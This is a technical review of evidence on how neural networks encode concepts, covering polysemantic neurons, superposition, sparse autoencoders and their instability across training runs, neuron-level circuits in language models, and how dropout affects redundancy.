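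This test may be too harsh in some cases. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so if a bus unit responds to a bus in the background of a street photograph with a different label, the test counts the response as an error. A unit may also represent a feature of an object rather than the whole object. Gale and colleagues think that unit 1199 responds to a feature that is more common in Monarch butterflies than in other classes. If that feature were a wing pattern, the unit could be a local code for the pattern and part of a distributed code for the butterfly.

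The researchers also showed volunteers artificial images generated to activate each unit as strongly as possible, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the next layer. But only 59.3% of the output units met this threshold, even though each is assigned a class by design. The method therefore misses many units that stand for an object, and it excludes colors and textures, which counted in the 2014 study.

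### A face network with mixed units

Other layers have units that look thoroughly mixed. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied the 512 units in the top layer of a network trained to recognise 58,020 people. They tested it on about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 other people, and measured how much of each unit's variation the person's identity, gender and viewpoint (the angle of the head) could explain:

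| Attribute | Units with a significant effect | Average share of a unit's variation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100% | 69.1% |
| Gender | 71.5% | 0.45% |
| Viewpoint | 54.7% | 0.20% |

The 69% share for identity is far above the roughly 16% that random numbers would give with only about six photographs per person. The gender figure may be too high because the test treated photographs of the same person as independent.

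Every unit helps to tell people apart, so a few are enough. The researchers compared pairs of photographs and calculated how often a pair showing the same person looked more alike than a pair showing different people. This happened 95% of the time with 16 randomly chosen units and 72% of the time with two, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting viewpoint took nearly half the units in the layer, and predictions from 32 units were no better than chance.

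Parde and colleagues call the units' information about identity non-redundant because the correlation was weaker than 0.17 for 95% of pairs. Such weak correlations show that the units were not copies of one another, but weakly correlated units can still provide overlapping information, as the units in the example with s and t did.

The attributes were much easier to separate along principal components. Identity lay mainly in the first 150 or so components, gender in those between about 150 and 200, and viewpoint in those after 200. Every unit's axis was about equally similar to components from all three ranges, so the researchers conclude that each unit mixes the three attributes. This is good evidence for the distribution claim in one layer. It also partly supports the direction claim, although each attribute occupied a range of directions rather than one.

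The face network also shows that mixed units can arise without a shortage of space. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the general point that neurons can respond to several features even when the layer has enough dimensions for all of them, because the features can lie along axes other than those of individual neurons.

### Polysemantic and recurring neurons in language models

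Early studies of language models found many polysemantic neurons. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In Gurnee and colleagues' 2023 probing study, each of the "social security" neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recalls two other discouraging results from 2023. In a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not think of any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

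A neuron's meaning might also depend on the random weights a model starts with. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* by comparing five GPT-2 models with different starting weights. They correlated the activations of neurons across the models over 100 million tokens and found that only 1–5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. Most of the neurons with counterparts had a clear interpretation.

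A neuron that appears in every training run is unlikely to be an arbitrary mixture of concepts, so these few neurons are evidence against the claim that representations are distributed. The other 95% or more may be arbitrary mixtures, or each run may divide the same concepts among its neurons differently.

The search has since reached models that work with tables instead of text. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, studied TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tables, as it made four kinds of prediction about emergency patients, such as whether they would need intensive care. The concepts were categories of diagnosis. For each concept, the researchers ranked all 2,304 neurons by their mutual information with it and gave each neuron a score:

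surprisal = −log(share of neurons with at least as much information)

A neuron's selectivity for a concept was its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts. If a neuron has surprisals of 6, 1 and 1 for three concepts, its selectivity for the first is 6/8, or 0.75.

Most neurons were not selective for any diagnosis. The best example, a neuron for congenital malformations, had a selectivity of 0.73 and a surprisal of 6.13, making it the fifth most informative of the 2,304 neurons. Knauer and Rodner state that they found no grandmother cells. Their chosen neurons were statistically significant in only two of the four tasks, and the test assumed that neurons are independent, which is doubtful within one network. Surprisal also depends only on rank, so a neuron can score highly for a concept even if no neuron contains much information about it.

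### The return to single neurons in 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that most apparently polysemantic neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Neurons in Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counted each sign as a separate "pole". Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles separately raises the single-function share, since a neuron with unrelated positive and negative responses counts as two single-function poles.

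Cammarata proposes that a neuron starts with one meaning and gradually adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final responses might think them unrelated. But this explanation makes "one job" a flexible category, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations one includes.

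*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic test in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers grouped each neuron's activations into roles, based on which other neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic. Using short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which made the task easier, and a description can list more than one role, so high accuracy doesn't show that a neuron has only one.

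A neuron's output can also be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a neuron in layer 28 adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Shone and Dunlap describe this neuron in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. So facts have distributed representations even where the neurons involved are readable.

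Some recent evidence concerns how many neurons a model uses, not how many meanings each neuron has. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the directions learned by sparse autoencoders. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in Qwen's experts to zero for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This damage is mild because it spares each token's strongest activations. The result is also little evidence about whether neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron that is rarely active can still respond to two unrelated things.

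That sparsity result came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. These are the results for the four families of models without experts:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
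| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold. Even if each of those neurons had a single clear function, the largest Gemma model would still combine hundreds of thousands of them to predict one token.

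## Decomposing activations into directions with sparse autoencoders

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. If networks do this, single neurons are often the wrong thing to study, and researchers need a way to find the directions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of n artificial features into m units, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct the list. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computed

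h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list of features, h holds the activations of the m units, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. Training minimised

Σ Iᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

With five features and two units, what the network stored depended on how rare the features were. When they were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks of this kind never stored more features than they had units.

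### Three features in two units

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with three features in two units, an example that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The three directions point 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is −0.5 for every pair. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applies the ReLU:

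| Features present | Activations | Dot products | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network reconstructs it perfectly because the ReLU removes the negative overlaps. When two are active, it reconstructs each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the network can't distinguish them from an empty input.

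Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p, independently of the others. The triangle's average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features a unit each and always guess the average, p, for the third, which has an error of p(1 − p).

| How often each feature is present | Error with two features stored, one guessed | Error with three features at 120° |
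|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

The triangle is better whenever p is below one third. Leaving out a feature causes error every time it appears, while superposition causes error only when two features appear together, which almost never happens when features are rare.

Shi and colleagues point out that superposition is another reason a linear probe can miss a feature that is present. Before the ReLU, the reading for feature 1 is x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃. A linear probe can explain at most two thirds of the feature's variation, however rare the features are, but the reading after the ReLU becomes almost perfect as they become rarer.

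Wide layers have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, since the number of these directions grows exponentially with the number of units. But these results come from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The best evidence from a language model is probably the three "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues note that even there, nobody counted more readable features than neurons.

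### Packing features and repeating them

Superposition and redundancy can both spread a feature over several units, but superposition fits many features into few units, while redundancy uses many units for one feature. They therefore differ in how well they tolerate the loss of units. If the triangle network loses its second unit, the three directions shrink to 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and features 2 and 3 can no longer be told apart. The earlier layer, with four units for the two features s and t, could lose any two units and still contain enough information to recover both features.

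Superposition fits the distribution claim very well, since each feature involves several units and each unit helps represent several features. It does not support the damage-tolerance claim, because it leaves little spare capacity, like the four-unit code with all 16 patterns in use. Losing one unit in a wide layer may still do little harm. If a direction is spread evenly over 1,000 units, losing one weakens the reading by only 0.1%. But this is because the layer is wide, and it would be just as true without superposition.

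### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the toy model, the directions are simply the columns of W. In a real network nobody knows them, or even how many there are. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from the activations alone, without labels. Researchers run a frozen model on a large amount of text and record a layer's activation vector h for each token. For each vector, the autoencoder first computes a long list of non-negative numbers,

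z = ReLU(W_enc × h + b_enc)

and then rebuilds the activations from them:

ĥ = W_dec × z + b_dec

The list z is usually many times longer than h. Each entry is the strength of one autoencoder feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The usual loss function, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) set out in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, has two parts:

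loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × Σ zᵢ

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

The penalty leads the autoencoder towards the right directions. Suppose its input is the activations (−0.5, 0.87), which the triangle network produces for feature 2. If the autoencoder's features point along the axes of the two units, it needs two of them, with strengths 0.5 and 0.87 and a total of 1.37. If one of its features points along w₂, it needs only that one, with a strength of 1. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has the smaller penalty.

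The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate every feature. If α is 0.1, for example, the loss is lowest when the strength is 0.95 instead of 1. Many newer designs, called TopK autoencoders, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

The method assumes that if a few directions are enough to rebuild each activation vector, they are the ones the network uses, and people will be able to recognise them. The loss does not measure whether the directions are meaningful.

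### The early results

The first results on language models were encouraging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained autoencoders on a model with 70 million parameters and found the features easier to describe than directions from older methods such as principal components, particularly in the early layers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published the same year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features. Many of these responded to one recognisable thing, such as DNA sequences or Hebrew text.

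In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues scaled the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features. The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

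Results like these support the claim that separate factors of variation correspond to separate directions, at least for the features that researchers examined. A direction that detects a concept and also changes what the model writes about it is better evidence than a successful probe. But some researchers hoped to go further and "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". That would require a single correct list of features. If such a list exists, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find roughly the same list.

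### Autoencoders trained from different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features. They used the same text in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45° or less) in both cases.

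Only 42% of the features were shared. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. For Llama 3 8B, two runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. The overlap was smaller for larger autoencoders and increased with longer training.

Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other autoencoder (similarity about 0.1) responded to fragments of foreign words. So each run apparently misses features that another run finds.

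The earlier paper *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun et al., 2024) was more reassuring, reporting that its training was robust to two different seeds. Paulo and Belrose explain that such results, with more than 90% of features shared in GPT-2, came from smaller autoencoders trained with the older penalty. They also found that this penalty gave better agreement than TopK.

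To investigate what the unstable features are, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They recorded how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The average may be higher than in the previous study partly because the test was looser. It compared only the decoder directions and allowed several features to match the same feature in another autoencoder.

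The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words (39%, compared with 11%). Because the unstable features were active less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing the stable ones still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

The unstable features also lay mostly in the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds

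(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in the second has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the first, so none would count as a match.

The stable features are good evidence that some factors have their own directions. For the other factors, the data seem to determine a space of several dimensions but not the separate directions within it. Some concepts may not have a single direction. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues in which language models represented the days of the week and the months as circles, each in a two-dimensional space. Moving a model's activations within that space changed its answers about dates. The interpretation is disputed because several one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer can also form a circle.

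### More training data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder only needs more data to find a stable set of features. They compared autoencoders trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million.

By most practical measures, the small budgets were almost enough. With 5 million tokens, one autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B preserved 99.3% of the model's predictive performance, compared with 99.5% for its reference. Some other scores, such as how well a written description predicted a feature's activity, were sometimes higher with less data. The features themselves were another matter. Using the same test as Paulo and Belrose, the researchers measured how many features in Gemma-2-2B matched the reference:

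| Tokens of training data | Shared features, older penalty | Shared features, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit across a batch of tokens instead of to each token. Trained on 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK autoencoder worked nearly as well as the reference but shared only one feature in 45 with it. Many different sets of directions can therefore reconstruct activations similarly well, so good reconstruction is almost no evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the network uses.

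Agreement rose steadily with more data, but the features may not eventually stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues' proof that they will assumes that there is one best set of features and that training finds it, and the experiment tests neither assumption. The experiment also varied the amount of data, not the random seed. In two of the three matched pairs that the researchers show, both features have the same number in their lists, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same starting weights. Autoencoders with different starting weights would probably agree less.

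### Random networks, random directions and simple probes

Researchers usually judge autoencoder features by asking a language model to describe what activates each one and then checking whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the features still received plausible descriptions. The activations still carried information about the words, as in the test of probes on copies of BERT with random weights. A feature that responds to the word "often" is easy to describe whether or not the network uses it.

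Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network, keeping its directions close to their random starting points throughout training. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Together with the results on random networks, this means a high interpretability score is weak evidence for the direction claim, because a direction can score well even if the network didn't learn it or the autoencoder didn't find it.

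Another way to test sparse autoencoders is to choose a concept in advance and see whether they isolate it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) does this, using simple probes as the comparison. Arora and colleagues cite the study as evidence that supervised methods often do better than sparse autoencoders. This is a problem for autoencoders more than for the direction claim. If a linear probe finds a concept that the autoencoder has missed or divided among several features, the concept can be read from a direction that the autoencoder failed to find.

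Probes have the advantage of labels, of course, and can't discover concepts that nobody thought to look for.

### A test on vision models

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (September 2026) measured how interpretable autoencoder features are in image models. They trained three types of autoencoder on three image models, using photographs of birds and everyday objects. To score a feature, they divided each image into 16 squares and had one model caption each square. A language model read the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated the feature, and guessed the concept. It then used its guess to predict the activations in ten other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

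| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Variation reconstructed | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the older penalty | about 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | about 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

Matching pursuit selects features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones did not. All three types of autoencoder reconstructed the activations well, but none had a high average interpretability score. As in the October study, an autoencoder could reconstruct activations well without finding meaningful features.

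The first two types are a poor test of superposition, however. An autoencoder that uses half of its features for every patch of an image isn't sparse in any useful sense, and the theory gives no reason to expect its features to be meaningful. The only type that was actually sparse scored highest in most comparisons. The captions also limit what the method can detect, since they leave out much of what is in an image. People who tried the same task on two features averaged 0.51 and 0.63, so even a clear concept doesn't give a score near 1. The researchers did not score the image models' own units, so the results don't show whether the autoencoders improved on them.

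The study also found that measures of interpretability mostly disagreed with one another. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) identifies one reason. A popular measure uses a second image model to check whether the pictures that activate a feature are alike, and its scores depend heavily on which model is used.

### Comparing neurons with autoencoder features

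The case for autoencoders rests on a comparison with neurons. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared the two in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on two properties. One was how much of the activations a set of directions can reconstruct. The other, which they call stability, was whether the directions overlap too much to be told apart. It has nothing to do with agreement between seeds. Their condition is

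largest overlap < 1 / (2K − 1)

where K is the number of directions active at once. With ordinary dot products, the triangle, whose overlaps have a size of 0.5, meets this condition only if one feature is active at a time. For two, the limit is 1/3.

Neurons lost no information but scored low on stability, while the features of published autoencoders were easier to tell apart but lost information. Hu and colleagues trained a new type of autoencoder that did well on both measures. Its features can be positive or negative and must pass a learned threshold. On text from Wikipedia, it reconstructed 97% of the variation in Gemma-2-2B. But only a few of its features matched one to one with an expert-made list of basic human concepts. Most concepts were spread over several features in different layers. The directions that best describe a network often seem to be finer than the factors people have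 names for. This is a problem for any version of the direction claim that takes its factors from a human list.

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues compared how many neurons and how many autoencoder features are needed to explain something a model does. For a given task, they looked for circuits made of each, where a circuit is a small set of parts that is enough for the task by itself.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars" it should prefer "have" to "has". There were four types of sentence, with 300 pairs for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. To test a circuit, the researchers fixed all the other parts of the same kind at their average activations and measured

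faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − baseline) / (preference of the intact model − baseline)

where the preference is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, and the baseline is the preference when all these parts are fixed. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else intact, which they call completeness. Suppose the preference is 4 in the intact model, 0 at baseline, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 without it. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness 0.05. A perfect circuit has values of 1 and 0.

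Earlier studies had found that circuits built from neurons were much larger than circuits built from autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues trace the gap partly to what those studies counted as a neuron. The studies had used the outputs of the down-projection, which mixes the hidden neurons together. Using the hidden neurons instead made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits the argument that single units are special only where the network applies a function to each of them separately.

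The researchers also had to choose how to estimate each neuron's importance. The standard method adds up gradients at several steps between a neuron's activations on two paired sentences, which gives noisy estimates. They instead used RelP, which takes one gradient through a simplified copy of the model with its non-linear steps held fixed. They used this copy only to choose the neurons and ran all the tests on the original model.

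With both changes, neuron circuits were as small as autoencoder circuits. Of the model's roughly 459,000 hidden neurons, about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The high completeness means that when those 200 neurons were fixed at their averages, the others did not restore the preference for the correct verb, so there was no effective backup for this task elsewhere in the feed-forward blocks.

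The attention heads keep running in this comparison, so the 200 neurons don't perform the task alone. The circuit is also less compact when measured in connections. Reaching a faithfulness of 80% required keeping about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons.

The second task was to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons for this question and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted these 23 into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier researchers had used learned features to find the same six groups in a different model.

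Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the wrong state capital. Changing just one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. The two reasoning steps therefore have partly separate neurons, and one can control each step without an autoencoder.

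### Does this contradict superposition?

A circuit of 200 neurons at first seems hard to reconcile with superposition. If features are spread across a whole layer in overlapping directions, even a simple task should involve thousands of neurons.

But features can share neurons without each feature using the whole layer. A layer of 100 neurons contains about 75 million different groups of five. If each feature uses a different group, the layer can represent far more features than it has neurons, even though each feature uses only 5% of the neurons. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which training produced a code of this kind. A network with 50 neurons had to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 rarely active inputs. When trained with the usual squared error, it handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. When trained with the fourth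 power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes much more heavily, it handled all 100. Each input used only five to seven neurons, so its circuit would look simple when traced on its own, even though each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs.

Some of the neurons in the Dallas circuit seem to belong to such a code. One of the two in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three that promote "Austin" is described as responding to "words ending in 'un'". Neither neuron is specific to its group's concept, but each helps represent that concept in combination with others. This resembles the distributed code of 1986 more than a set of grandmother cells, except that each pattern involves only a few units.

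The result of Arora and colleagues refutes the common assumption that researchers need learned directions to find small circuits. It doesn't refute superposition, because the neurons in these circuits may also serve many unrelated tasks. Researchers could test this by tracing hundreds of different tasks in the same model and counting how often each neuron appears. If most neurons appeared in only one kind of task, as the recent work on neurons with a single role would suggest, superposition would explain much less about language models than researchers have assumed since 2022.

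## Changing the training: dropout, selectivity penalties and sparse weights

Ablations, probes and sparse autoencoders can show how a trained network encodes something, but not whether it could have learned the task with a different encoding. Suppose removing a unit that responds to beds sharply lowers a network's accuracy on bedrooms. The later layers learned their weights while that unit was present, so the drop in accuracy shows only that they rely on it. A network that never developed such a unit might recognise bedrooms just as well.

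Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raised this objection to ablation studies of selective units in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. The alternative is to train networks in a way that discourages one kind of code and compare them with ordinary ones. If both are equally accurate, the task didn't require that code. They also argue in a position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), that studies of single neurons too often assume a neuron's properties matter to the network without testing whether they do.

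### Less fragile or more duplicated

The dropout claim is that units stop depending on particular partners and that the network encodes features redundantly. These are separate effects, because a network can become less fragile without making many copies of each feature. Suppose a layer has to hold two independent bits, a and b. The table uses two averages from Gutknecht and colleagues, which measure how many units can each provide a typical piece of information alone (redundancy) and how many units are each necessary for it (vulnerability).

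| What the units hold | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1 |
| a, a, b, b | 2 | 0 |
| a, b, and whether a and b differ | 1.5 | 0 |

In the last row, no unit is a copy of another, yet the layer can lose any one of them without losing information. If the unit for a fails, b and the third unit still determine a. Error-correcting codes work this way. Gutknecht and colleagues analyse a standard one that adds three check bits to a four-bit message. Without noise, only one of the seven bits gives a particular message bit by itself, but the other six together can reconstruct it. This kind of redundancy fits Srivastava and colleagues' expectation that dropout would not simply produce copies.

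Gutknecht and colleagues also tested a simple form of dropout on their digit classifiers. During training, they silenced one randomly chosen unit in one of the five-unit layers each time the network processed an input. This reduced the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and hardly changed the network's accuracy. After training, removing a single unit from a layer trained this way lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8–16.9% in the ordinary networks. Redundancy rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers.

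This is good evidence that dropout makes a network less dependent on individual units, and it suggests that copying isn't the main reason. But the layers were tiny, and the researchers always silenced exactly one unit. Ordinary dropout often silences several at once, which makes it more useful for the network to encode the same information in several ways.

### Robustness up to the training rate

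Morcos and colleagues expected dropout to make networks copy information across units, but only as much as the dropout rate requires. Dropout does harm only when it removes every copy at once. With 30% of units dropped, four random units are all absent only 0.8% of the time, so four copies are enough and dropout does little to encourage a fifth. But with 80% dropped, all four are absent 41% of the time.

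To test this, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, using either true or shuffled labels. Each hidden layer had 2,048 units. All the networks lost very little accuracy on their training images until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels.

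The networks with shuffled labels behaved as if they had made just enough copies to tolerate the dropout used in training. But Morcos and colleagues did not look for copies, and the result could occur without them. Training with 30% dropout rewards a network for being accurate with about 30% of its units missing, so any code that achieves this would give the same curve, including one like the code in the last row of the table.

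Networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates. If dropout controlled the number of copies, higher rates should have produced more robust networks. A wide network that has learned a general rule may already have so much spare capacity that a small change in dropout makes no visible difference.

### Why dropout can favor copies

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, give a mathematical reason to expect copying. They consider a network with one output, trained with squared error, that uses dropout only in its last hidden layer. Averaged over all the random choices of units, the loss is

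loss with dropout = ordinary loss + (1 − p)/(2np) × Σ cᵢⱼ²

where p is the probability of keeping a unit, n is the number of training examples, and cᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit j to the output for example i. The contribution is the unit's activation multiplied by its outgoing weight. Dropout therefore acts like a penalty on large contributions from individual units.

Suppose two units have to produce an output of 4 for one image and 2 for another. They can divide the work in several ways:

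| Contributions of unit 1 | Contributions of unit 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 20 |
| 4 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 20 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 10 |

All three solutions give the right outputs, but the penalty is lowest when the two units do the same thing. With ten identical units, the sum would fall to 2. Having each unit handle one image has no advantage over having a single unit handle both.

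In experiments with dropout, Zhang and Xu found what they call condensation, in which the input weights of many units line up in a few directions. Units that replace negative values with zero have proportional outputs if their input weights and biases are aligned, so they are copies apart from their scale. In one experiment, a network with 1,000 hidden units learned to imitate a network with one. The 1,000 units ended up with just two orientations when trained with dropout, but did not condense without it.

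The researchers also tested whether any kind of noise would cause condensation. Training on only two examples at a time makes the weight updates noisy, but it did not cause significant condensation. Adding the penalty to the loss without dropping any units caused significant condensation and reproduced most of dropout's gain in accuracy. After training on 1,000 images of digits, networks with either dropout or the penalty classified more than 88% of new images correctly, compared with 79% for a network with neither.

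These results are the best evidence that dropout can cause copying. Most of the tasks were very simple, though, and when one unit is enough for a task, giving the other 999 units in a 1,000-unit network different functions would not improve performance. The researchers also chose starting weights for which ordinary training does not produce condensation, which made the effect of dropout easier to see. They found a weaker effect in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where dropout reduced the number of distinct orientations needed to match all the units' input weights.

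### Redundancy in small networks

Proca and colleagues trained small networks on copying and XOR tasks, and the networks became more redundant as the dropout rate rose from 0 to 50%. In the copying task, dropout also reduced how much information the network kept about the irrelevant input bit.

Dropout's effect on robustness depended on the task. With dropout, the copying networks could lose more than half their units before their performance suffered. The XOR networks could lose more of their least synergistic units than without dropout, but removing the most synergistic ones still quickly did serious damage. Higher average redundancy therefore doesn't necessarily protect the combinations of units that the answer depends on.

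Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, approached the question by counting features. They trained sparse autoencoders on a layer's activations and calculated

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total strength of all the features. They call F the number of effective features. Four equally strong features give F = 4. If one of the four has 97% of the total strength and the others have 1% each, F is only about 1.2.

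The networks had 16 to 128 hidden units and solved several problems that depended on whether a group of bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to 50%, with larger reductions in narrow networks than in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout forces each feature to occupy several units, which leaves room for fewer features.

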